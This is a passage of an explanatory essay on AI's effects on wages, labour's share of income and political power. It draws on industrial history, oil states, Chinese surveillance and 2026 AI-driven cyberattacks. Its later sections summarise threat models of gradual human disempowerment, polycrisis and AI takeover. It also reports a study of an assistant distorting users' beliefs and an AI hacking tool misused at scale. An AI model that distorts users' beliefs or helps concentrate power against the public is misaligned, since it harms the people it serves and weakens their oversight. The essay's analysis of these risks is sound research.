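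These explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If Allen is right, society may only need to wait for owners to invest their profits. But in his model, investment eventually made labour scarce because a factory owner who bought more looms also needed more people to run them. A company that buys more computing power may need fewer people, in which case labour's share could keep falling however much owners invest. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, waiting is not enough, because the outcome depends on what inventors choose to build and how much power workers have.

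### Was there a pause at all?

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the claim that capitalists gained at workers' expense. Using newer data on prices and output, he estimates that labour's share of national income rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. The share going to profits also rose a great deal, but at the expense of landlords.

Workers' share of income can hold steady while their living standards lag behind output, because workers mostly buy things other than what they make. Suppose a mill worker produces 100 yards of cloth a week, which sells for 200 pence, and gets half of that. A better machine doubles output to 200 yards, but the price of cloth halves. The week's cloth still sells for 200 pence and the worker still gets 100, which buys no more bread than before. The gain goes to people who buy cloth, and many of Britain's customers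 lived abroad. Crafts cites figures showing that a given quantity of British exports bought 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801.

Estimates of the wage rise between 1780 and 1840 also vary, from 12% to 46.5%, mainly because historians disagree about what prices workers paid. Allen thinks the highest estimate rests on a poor price index, but even with that index he finds a pause in wage growth, though a less dramatic one.

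Other economists accept that wages stagnated but attribute this mostly to population growth. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race between Population and Technology*, estimate that before 1760 England's population could grow by only 0.4% a year without wages falling. Industry raised that limit to 1.5%, but the population then grew almost that fast because people married younger and fewer died in epidemics. In a simulation without these demographic changes, real wages grow by 1.15% a year from 1780 to 1840, enough to double them, whereas they actually grew by 0.15% a year. Bouscasse and colleagues, who estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870, also attribute the stagnation to population growth. In Allen's own model, the stagnation disappears when he removes population growth. But he points out that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so population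 growth cannot be the only cause.

On Allen's reading, the pessimistic case has a precedent in which a technology made a country much richer while most of its people waited about sixty years for a fair share. This supports premise 4, that correction comes more slowly than harm, though it also shows that correction did come. If Crafts is right about labour's share, the precedent largely disappears. He says economists who want a historical example of machines taking income from labour "must look elsewhere".

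The population reading counts against the pessimist, because it compares workers' wages with what they would have been without industry. More people would have competed for the same land and jobs, and wages would have fallen. Crafts and Mills also simulate this case, and wages drop to 12% of their 1780 level by 1840. They admit this is unrealistic, since people would have had fewer children long before then. But if they are even roughly right, British workers were better off with the machines, however little their pay rose. On any of these readings, the handloom weavers lost out, which no historian seriously disputes.

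### Electrification in the United States

American workers benefited much more from electricity, though they also had to wait. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power in American factories in 1899. By 1929 they supplied about 80%. As the economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), factory owners gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with one big motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

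Manufacturers increased their output by more than half during the 1920s with about the same number of workers, but wages did not keep up. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimate that the richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income in 1928. The broad gains came mainly after the Depression and the Second World War. Between 1947 and 1973, the income of a typical American family roughly doubled after inflation.

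Electricity created many new jobs for electricians, office staff and people who made or sold appliances, and schools could prepare people for them. The share of young Americans finishing high school rose from about 9% in 1910 to about half in 1940, whereas literacy and schooling had barely increased during Britain's early industrialisation. Congress protected the right to join a union in 1935 and set a national minimum wage in 1938. Union membership rose from roughly one worker in eight in the early 1930s to about one in three by the end of the Second World War.

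Economists disagree about how much each of these changes contributed. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz emphasise schooling in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). Henry Farber and colleagues find that unions substantially reduced inequality mid-century. Congress had also restricted immigration in the 1920s, which made workers scarcer, and the war brought wage controls and high taxes on the rich. All this happened within about thirty years in one country, so nobody can fully separate the causes. Rowena Gray finds that electricity increased demand for clerical work but reduced demand for skilled manual work in the middle of the pay scale.

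Operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women until the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of its network between 1920 and 1940. Operators were replaced one city at a time, so James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could compare cities that switched early with those that switched late. A decade after the switch, women who had already been operators were more likely to have a worse-paid job or none. But young women who came of age after the switch were just as likely to work as before, because offices and restaurants hired them instead.

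American workers gained from electrification under conditions that many of today's workers lack. Only about one in ten American workers now belongs to a union. A pessimist can fairly say that electricity benefited workers because law and schooling changed alongside it, and that a divided legislature may not make such changes again.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Forecasts about AI and jobs often describe exposure, meaning that AI can do or help with many of a job's tasks. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimate that AI may affect as many as 40% of jobs, Knowable Magazine reports. Exposed workers may also become more productive and more valuable, so this is not a forecast that 40% of workers will lose their jobs. Predictions of actual losses have varied widely. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs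 within five years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said AI has so far replaced fewer workers than he expected.

The most detailed measurements come from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used this payroll data to compare people aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and found a 16% gap in employment. In an August 2026 revision, with data to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has grown to 19%. The gap compares the two groups, so it does not mean that employers have cut 19% of the exposed jobs. If they employed 10% more young people in less exposed work, a 19% gap would mean about 11% fewer in exposed work.

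Employers have created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young people's employment has fallen mostly in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace their tasks, and is flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their work. Base pay has not adjusted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses.

They also list reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies or allow for higher interest rates, so the end of the technology industry's hiring boom is unlikely to explain all of it.

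Fairlie and Wu looked for the same problem in the government's monthly household survey and did not find it. Unemployment among recent graduates rose in the summer of 2026, as it does every summer, but not significantly more than among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not yet looked for one did not change this result.

Both findings could be true. Suppose 40 of every 100 graduates would normally have taken exposed jobs. With a 19% shortfall, about 8 of those 40 don't get one. If 6 of the 8 find other work, unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points, which is hard to detect in a survey that reaches few recent graduates. Those 6 may still earn less than they hoped, and Turchin would count them among the surplus elites who make politics unstable.

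French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. They also report that fewer contracts are ending, and that firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people in total as other firms. Hiring may therefore have fallen partly because fewer departing workers need replacing.

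A larger American estimate is less convincing. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But April 2023 was only a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, too soon for most firms to have reorganised around it. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

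Evidence about new jobs is even thinner. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers, in which about 3% (roughly 40 people) said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 6% (roughly 75) said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. The survey also misses much of the harm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because people who aren't hired seldom know why.

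### Labour's share of income

American workers' share of business income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. On a different measure covering the whole economy, pay and benefits were 49.6% of income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of income.

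Most of the decline in labour's share of income happened before AI could have caused it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the share for the business sector at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and mostly 54–57% since 2010. The recent drop still matters, because if labour's share had stayed at 55%, total pay would now be about 4% higher, assuming the same output.

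AI could also lower workers' share of income without replacing anyone. Imagine an economy with an income of 100, of which workers get 55. A chip maker then adds 5 to income, paying 1 in wages and keeping 4 as profit. Workers now earn 56, but their share has fallen from 55% to 53.3%. The boom in data-centre spending may be having this effect, and economists cannot distinguish it from displacement using national figures alone.

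Productivity figures show little sign of a transformed economy either. American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the Second World War. Modest growth is not entirely reassuring, however. In the task model, the wage bill would fall despite output growth of 2.1% if machines took over more than about 2% of workers' tasks in the same year.

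Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement" and had added some jobs. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that he expects much to depend on competition among AI companies. If many of them sell AI cheaply, small businesses can use it to grow, but if a few dominate, their owners may keep most of the gains.

### Whether AI will take the new tasks too

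In Britain and the United States, people recovered partly by moving into work that machines could not yet do. A power loom could not keep accounts, drive a train or repair another loom. An AI model that has learned one kind of office work can often do another, so it may be able to do a new task as soon as somebody thinks of it.

In a hypothetical economy, workers do 60 of the 100 tasks. Each decade, machines take over 10 of the workers' tasks, and 10 new tasks replace 10 obsolete ones that machines used to do.

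| Who does the new tasks | Workers' tasks after 50 years | Yearly growth in output needed to keep the wage bill steady |
|---|---|---|
| People do all of them | 60 | None |
| People and AI do half each | 35 | 1.1% |
| AI does all of them | 10 | 3.6% |

Total pay could hold steady even if AI took half of the new tasks, because that would require growth of 1.1% a year, which is ordinary. If AI took them all, output would have to grow sixfold in fifty years just to keep total pay where it was, and the owners' income would rise more than thirteenfold over the same period.

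The economist Anton Korinek told Knowable Magazine that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could perform any cognitive task, might leave "few unique economic roles for human workers". Research is a good test of whether AI can do new tasks, because proving an unsolved conjecture means doing something nobody has done before. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, so AI is already doing some new tasks.

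David Autor, an economist at MIT, is more hopeful because he thinks AI can help people without advanced degrees do work that now requires a doctor or an engineer. This would create new tasks for many people in the middle of the pay scale. In one study, health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound used an AI tool to take good images. Workers may not keep the new tasks, though, because a tool that guides a technician through each step could later guide a robot.

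People might keep their jobs even if AI could do every task, since computing power is limited and companies would use it where it earned the most. But the price of that computing power would limit wages. If AI can do an hour's translation work for £2, few clients will pay a human translator £10. Work in which people value a human presence would escape this limit, and Korinek mentions childcare, psychotherapy and religious counselling. Such work could employ many more people than it does now, but customers would still need enough income to pay for it.

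Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants governments to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services. He reasons that people with several job offers can demand better pay. His plan would preserve the need for workers, which helped earlier generations win higher wages and the vote. But it depends on governments choosing to fund those jobs, and people whose labour nobody needs would find it harder to pressure governments into funding them.

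## Whether governments and owners will still need the public

Workers in Britain and the United States eventually gained from industrialisation partly because employers and governments needed them. Some pessimists think AI will end that dependence and lead to gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because people influence them. People do this deliberately when they vote and choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a selfish ruler therefore has a reason to keep most people healthy and fairly content.

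Suppose a government spends £50,000 on a child's schooling and later collects £90,000 more in tax because the child grows up to earn more. The treasury gains £40,000, so even a finance minister who doesn't care about children will pay for schools. If AI then does most skilled work and the extra tax falls to £10,000, the same schooling loses the treasury £40,000. Parents still want good schools, but now they have to rely on their votes or the minister's kindness to get them.

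History offers some support for this step. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. Governments that asked ordinary men to fight had to offer the public something in return.

Competition drives the replacement of people by AI. A manager who keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose customers to a competitor who uses AI, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals if it does the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to reach decision-making, art and even companionship. They also argue that AI will act on existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. For example, a betting company that profits from addicts could use AI to find and keep more of them.

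The public's economic and political losses reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend some of the savings on lobbying against a tax on AI and persuading the public that human staff are wasteful. Laws and opinions that favour replacement then make the company richer. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think, and better tools for shaping their opinions. People who try to use politics to protect their economic position may find that they have lost political influence too.

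Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become global and permanent. It could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive takes land and energy that more powerful systems might use for something else. They say making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this process.

It is doubtful that governments would treat people worse just because they had less incentive to look after them, since governments already spend heavily on people whose work they do not need. The United States devotes more than a third of its federal budget to Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support retired people. Retired people vote in large numbers, and few politicians dare to cut their benefits. A pessimist can reply that pensioners are safe because most other voters work and expect to retire. No democracy has yet had a majority whose work nobody needed.

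### Carvalho's version

Carvalho fears a similar outcome but describes it as a conflict between people. In his scenario, the owners and political allies of AI gain enormous power while everyone else loses power. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, think even the owners could lose control. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would do extreme damage.

In this scenario, the leading AI companies gradually merge with the state. A government that fears China and badly needs economic growth exempts them from rules on land, energy and data. It also finances them, guards their models against theft and limits competition between them. As people outside these companies lose their jobs, income tax receipts fall just when more people need welfare. The government then has to get its money from the AI companies, which can bargain over public spending.

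Owners also stop needing other people. Carvalho points out that even a feudal lord depended on a steward, a blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food. A rich family with enough robots could grow its own food and make its own clothes. It would pay no wages and sell nothing, so the state would have little to tax. Students would also have less reason to learn skills that AI already has. Each generation would be less capable than the last, which would give employers more reason to automate. Carvalho therefore thinks national output could shrink, contrary to the usual expectation that AI will at least make countries richer.

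The self-sufficient estate is the least convincing part of Carvalho's argument. Robots need chips, spare parts and raw materials from all over the world, and a family that tried to make everything itself would live worse than one that traded. But the main point does not depend on self-sufficiency, because owners could trade with one another and still have little use for anyone else.

Cheap AI would weaken the first of these mechanisms, because no company could threaten to cut off a country that could run its own models. Carvalho thought AI was more likely to become cheap after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable free model in January 2025. The best freely available models have since stayed only months behind the leading ones, though heavy spending on data centres suggests that the big companies expect scale to remain an advantage. Carvalho warns that profits might also go to whoever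 dominates the applications built on top of the models. Cheap AI also wouldn't make owners need workers, even if there were many more owners.

Carvalho's remedies follow from his concern with human power. He wants competition authorities to track who controls companies, as well as each company's share of its market. Someone who owns 51% of a firm that owns 51% of a second firm, which owns 51% of a third, can control all three but is entitled to only 13% of the third firm's profits. A regulator who looked at each market separately could miss this. He also suggests choosing some legislators by lot, which would make them harder to buy in advance, and wants other rich countries to develop their own AI so they don't depend on the United States.

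### What oil-rich states reveal

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples are oil producers. In theory, a government that collects little tax faces less pressure to explain its spending and can use oil income to buy support or pay for police. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI models, relies on this comparison to argue that governments will lose interest in their citizens once AI companies provide most of their revenue.

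The political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known early test in 2001. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and religion. But the link could be a historical coincidence. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there.

The economist Kevin Tsui addressed part of this problem by studying what happened after countries discovered oil. He estimates that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq had, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after thirty years. The estimate is less precise when he uses discoveries per person, arguably the better measure of how rich a government becomes.

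In 2011, however, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no tendency for income from oil and minerals to promote dictatorship, and some signs of the reverse. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They also compared these countries with neighbours that had few such resources.

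Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that oil's effect changed during this long period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies only after governments took over the industry. This explanation is plausible because the theory concerns money that reaches the government. It also suggests that the effect of AI will depend on who collects the income. If AI companies keep most of their profits, citizens may have more to fear from the companies than from a government that no longer depends on its citizens.

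Luis Martínez tested the role of taxes more directly by comparing how local governments within one country, Colombia, used extra property tax and extra oil royalties. The tax money improved services such as schooling and water more than the royalties did. Both cases involved the same officials, courts and voters, so differences between national cultures cannot explain the result.

Even so, oil money does not make rulers indifferent to public anger. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Saudi citizens got money but no power to choose their government. This resembles Kemp's "silicon Goliath", where people could be comfortable but unable to change who rules them.

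The Gulf states also complicate the idea that being needed gives people influence. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they have almost no political power. Employers can replace them and the government can deport them. Workers gain influence when they are both hard to replace and able to organise, so AI could weaken them long before it makes them unnecessary.

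### Norway

Norway is the standard counterexample. When it found large amounts of oil in 1969, it already had a constitution from 1814, votes for all adults since 1913, strong unions and an honest civil service. It taxes oil profits at 78% and puts the government's oil income into a public fund, which was worth about $2 trillion by late 2025, or roughly $360,000 per Norwegian. The government tries to spend no more than the fund's expected return, about 3% a year. Norway remains one of the world's most democratic countries.

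The timing matters because people who could already vote decided what to do with the money. Most of the evidence against oil is likewise that it helps dictatorships last longer, and evidence that it destroys established democracies is weaker. The main warning is Venezuela, which kept an elected government on oil income for four decades before Hugo Chávez used an oil boom to weaken its courts and opposition.

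Norway offers less reassurance about AI than it seems to, because its government still needs its people. Its oil fund pays for only about a quarter of public spending, and most of the rest comes from taxes on people and businesses outside the oil industry. Norway's experience is therefore a weak guide to what would happen in a country that got all its income from AI.

Replacing workers and soldiers with AI would also make rulers less dependent on the public than oil-funded dictatorships have been. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut production by more than half, and in February 1979 the army declared that it would not fight for the shah's government. The shah's oil income had not freed him from needing workers and soldiers. AI that could run the oilfields and police the streets would have removed both checks. However, ordinary people can also use AI to organise protests,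 which they cannot do with an oilfield.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether AI already helps a government control its people. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

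Local security agencies bought more of this technology after unrest, mostly within three months. Something else, such as a fast-growing economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore also used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but gives officials no other obvious reason to buy cameras. Unrest predicted from the weather led to similar purchases.

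It is harder to test whether the technology works, because the places that buy the most of it also have the most unrest, so a simple comparison could make the cameras appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much protests increased in each place during weather that usually brings people out. In an invented example, a dry week raises the number of protests from 4 to 10 in a city with few cameras, but only from 6 to 8 in a city with many. The second city has more protests in an ordinary week, but its smaller increase suggests that the cameras deter people. The researchers found this pattern, but not for AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought, so general wealth or enthusiasm for technology probably does not explain it.

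Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police, and a larger share of those they hired had skilled desk jobs. This is direct evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI can replace people whose cooperation a ruler needs, such as police officers, who unlike cameras may refuse to act against a neighbour.

Repression also helped the companies. Two years after its first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6%. Much of this software was for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. In other research that Carvalho cites, the same economists found that China sells surveillance AI to many other countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

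Beraja and colleagues caution that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI, and events since then support them. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 lockdowns despite the government's years of investment in surveillance, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. The police later traced some of the protesters, which may discourage future protests. The study is good evidence that AI makes an existing dictatorship harder to challenge, but it cannot show whether AI would turn a democracy into one.

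### Voters and rival owners

People in democracies can change the law whether or not anyone needs their labour. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is mainly about legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that protection against most kinds of disempowerment has to be political, since people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a strong reply as long as elections are fair and governments obey the results. But it assumes that voters will keep the power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose, so it cannot by itself prove them wrong.

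Rivalry among the powerful has protected the public before. In 1867 Britain's Conservative government roughly doubled the number of voters, partly to outdo the Liberals. Owners of competing AI companies may also want different laws and need public support to get them. They compete for customers too, which keeps prices down. But this competition also pushes each company to replace its staff with AI. And politicians have no reason to court voters whose support would not help them win.

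*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone could. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, its income goes to the people who own it. The owners would have AI advisers to warn them about threats to their position. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so the people in charge could agree to avoid a race that would ruin them all. The post guesses that, if AI systems do what people want, all humans losing power is a tenth as likely as either a disaster from disobedient AI or an extreme concentration of power among people.

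That figure is only a guess, but the distinction is useful. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that formal ownership may survive the loss of real control, as it has for the British king, in whose name the government still collects taxes. But kings noticed when they were losing power. Parliament's forces fought Charles I and beheaded him, and James II fled the country. Today's presidents and billionaires seem unlikely to give up control more quietly. Still, most people losing their influence is enough for the pessimistic case, so this criticism mainly favours Carvalho's version over the original.

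The post's other main objection is that a slow process gives people years to see what is going wrong, and they would have powerful AI to help them respond. Jedlička also expects a response, but he thinks it will differ between countries. The European Union may absorb the shock better than the United States because it has stronger protection for workers. He also notes that AI threatens highly skilled people, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. But he expects people whose income depends on AI to form a powerful bloc to defend the technology.

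His historical examples suggest that people need to act early, since a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI, because studios still needed their scripts. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, when employers had begun to manage without them, and the government sent in troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

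### Sharing the ownership

A government could also spread the income from AI by taxing it. Suppose output is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. AI then raises output to 300 but cuts wages to 30, so owners receive 270. A tax of about 11% on the owners' income would restore the workers' income to 60. If AI raised output only to 110 and wages still fell to 30, the tax would have to be 37.5%, but the owners would keep 50, up from 40. As long as total output rises, a country can afford to compensate everyone who loses, but it is difficult to collect the money and to keep the promise to compensate them.

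Owners can move profits abroad, and Carvalho expects this to hurt countries outside the United States most, because they would be trying to tax American companies. *Position* argues for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and for introducing it soon, while governments still depend on ordinary taxpayers and have a reason to help them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for every stage up to an economy in which AI does all essential production, research and decision-making. In that economy, people would depend completely on whoever could stop the payments.

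Ownership might be safer than an annual payment. In an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman proposed taxing capital instead of labour and using the money to give citizens a direct share of ownership. Alaska offers a partial test. It has invested part of its oil income in a public fund since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help reduce a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans therefore had no enforceable right to the fund's income. Shares in each citizen's name would be harder to take away, though some people would sell them, and a government that no longer feared its citizens could still confiscate them.

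AI may also strengthen citizens directly. It already helps Americans without lawyers bring court cases, and it could help people read a budget or challenge a benefits decision. Falling prices will not make the two sides equal, because a large company can always buy more AI than its opponent. But someone who previously had no help gains more from a cheap adviser than a company with many lawyers gains from one more.

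### How to tell whether it is happening

Automation alone is poor evidence of disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. A hospital that lets AI read every scan has not lost control if its managers can still replace the system. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking signs such as AI's share of the economy and its part in making law. The following signs would test the central argument more closely:

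| Sign | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments stop relying on taxes from people | Absent: individual income and payroll taxes provide over four fifths of American federal revenue |
| Labour's share of income falls because of AI | Unclear: the share is at a record low in the United States, but most of the fall came before AI |
| Rulers need fewer police and soldiers | Partly present: Chinese agencies with more facial recognition hire fewer police, but Ukraine still needs conscripts as well as drones |
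| Governments cut services because people's work has lost its value | No clear case |
| Elections no longer change who governs | Present in some countries, for reasons that mostly predate AI; absent in the United States, where Congress changed hands in November 2026 |
| Officials cannot withdraw an AI system that the public rejects | No clear national case |

People may also give up influence voluntarily by letting AI make their personal decisions. *Who's in Charge* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. With more than a billion people using AI, even that rate could affect many people. However, people who rely on AI for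 personal decisions can still vote, and the study treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem than the cases it examined.

The most informative sign would be a change in how governments treat voters who have lost their jobs. If a region lost a large share of its jobs to AI and its schools and clinics then declined faster than those of equally poor regions where people still worked, Kulveit and colleagues' central claim would gain real support. If politicians instead spent more on the region to win votes, as they do on pensioners, the claim would look much weaker. AI has so far displaced too few people to make this comparison possible.

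## Whether harms combine faster than societies can correct them

People could live with many of AI's harms if governments, courts and companies corrected them quickly. Premise 4 of the pessimistic case is that harms arise faster than these institutions can correct them. One reason to believe this is that one harm can slow the correction of another, because a government busy with one emergency has fewer people to deal with the next.

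### Bales's model of a polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more harm by interacting than they would separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) describes how AI might cause one. The model consists of three claims. First, AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. Second, these harms will interact and become much worse. Third, the combined harm will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential through, for example, extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

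Bales assumes a world that resembles today's in important ways. No single government or company dominates it, and change is slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools. No AI agent pursues a goal without limit, like the machine in the thought experiment that conquers the world to make paperclips. But AI keeps getting more capable and takes on a central role in the economy, the military and research. His model therefore suits the pessimistic case, which also doesn't begin with an AI takeover.

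The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Suppose a government has 100 officials who handle emergencies. A wave of cyberattacks needs 70 of them, and a sudden rise in benefit claims needs 60. The government can cope with either alone, but if both come in the same month, they need 130 officials, and the work of 30 people goes undone.

Bales thinks there are four ways AI's harms could weaken a society's ability to respond. Emergencies could use up staff and money, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals, and a long series of them might leave people defeatist. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that reduces state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated estates, and so have less reason to use their power to fix the problems. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what has gone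 wrong.

His third claim is much more speculative, as he admits. He suggests that a weakened society might hand most decisions to AI systems, fail to resist an AI takeover or let a few people seize extreme power. The pessimistic case doesn't depend on this claim.

Bales argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who consider how a mission could fail without predicting that it will. He also sets AI's benefits aside, though he allows in his notes that AI might strengthen government and that a dramatic accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms. This approach is reasonable when exploring how things could go wrong. But premise 4 compares the speed of harm with the speed of correction, and Bales examines only the forces that make correction slower.

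### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In a paper finished in February 2025, Bales described AI models' hacking abilities as rudimentary. By the autumn of 2026 criminals were using AI to attack organisations around the world, so part of his argument can now be tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* warns that evidence for one step in a chain of harms does not support the whole chain. In this case, the evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones.

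NCSC's *Cyber chief*, an announcement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes British organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap". The centre's head, Richard Horne, said that AI had not invented new forms of attack but could find and exploit, on a huge scale, old weaknesses that organisations had left unrepaired. This is what the amplification thesis predicts. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise forecasts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

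Attackers then got a tool that could exploit the faults. ARTEX, a free program that uses AI to test networks for weaknesses, came out in July 2026, and people were misusing it within weeks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the program disappeared from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 8 October. By 24 November a search had found 8,427 exposed copies, 7,596 of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers, but withdrawing the program did not stop it from spreading. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

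Attacks increased soon afterwards. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the British centre had seen the increase since September. Attackers combined tools such as ARTEX with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. On 5 December the FBI warned, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), of largely automated campaigns against governments, police and critical infrastructure since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as the Trump administration requires.

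Japan has published the most detailed figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), by Nippon.com's staff. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold. The regulator's count of people affected since April reached 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, because it counted anyone caught in several leaks more than once.

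These figures probably overstate the rise in separate attacks, because each affected company files its own report and many companies store data with the same supplier. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on a single service, KARTE, that exposed data from about 2,200 companies. A private survey counted 237 breaches in Japan that month. Of these, 52 came through outside suppliers, compared with fewer than 10 a month until the summer. It is also unclear how many of the attackers used AI. Still, the KARTE attack is good evidence that one failure can now spread to thousands of organisations.

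There is much weaker evidence that the attacks have disrupted essential services. Cyberattacks can do such damage, as WannaCry did in 2017 when it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The American cyber security agency says it has responded to "numerous" automated attacks on public bodies and critical infrastructure. But Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that officials blamed technical faults for most of the large American outages that autumn. The Department of Agriculture was an exception, reporting a security incident.

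Nor is there good evidence yet for the last step, in which cyberattacks make a society worse at handling its other problems. So far they have mostly prompted people to act. Japan's government promised a package of emergency measures in October, and software developers are using AI to find faults before attackers do. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Horne as saying that the Linux project, whose software runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand faults in a month.

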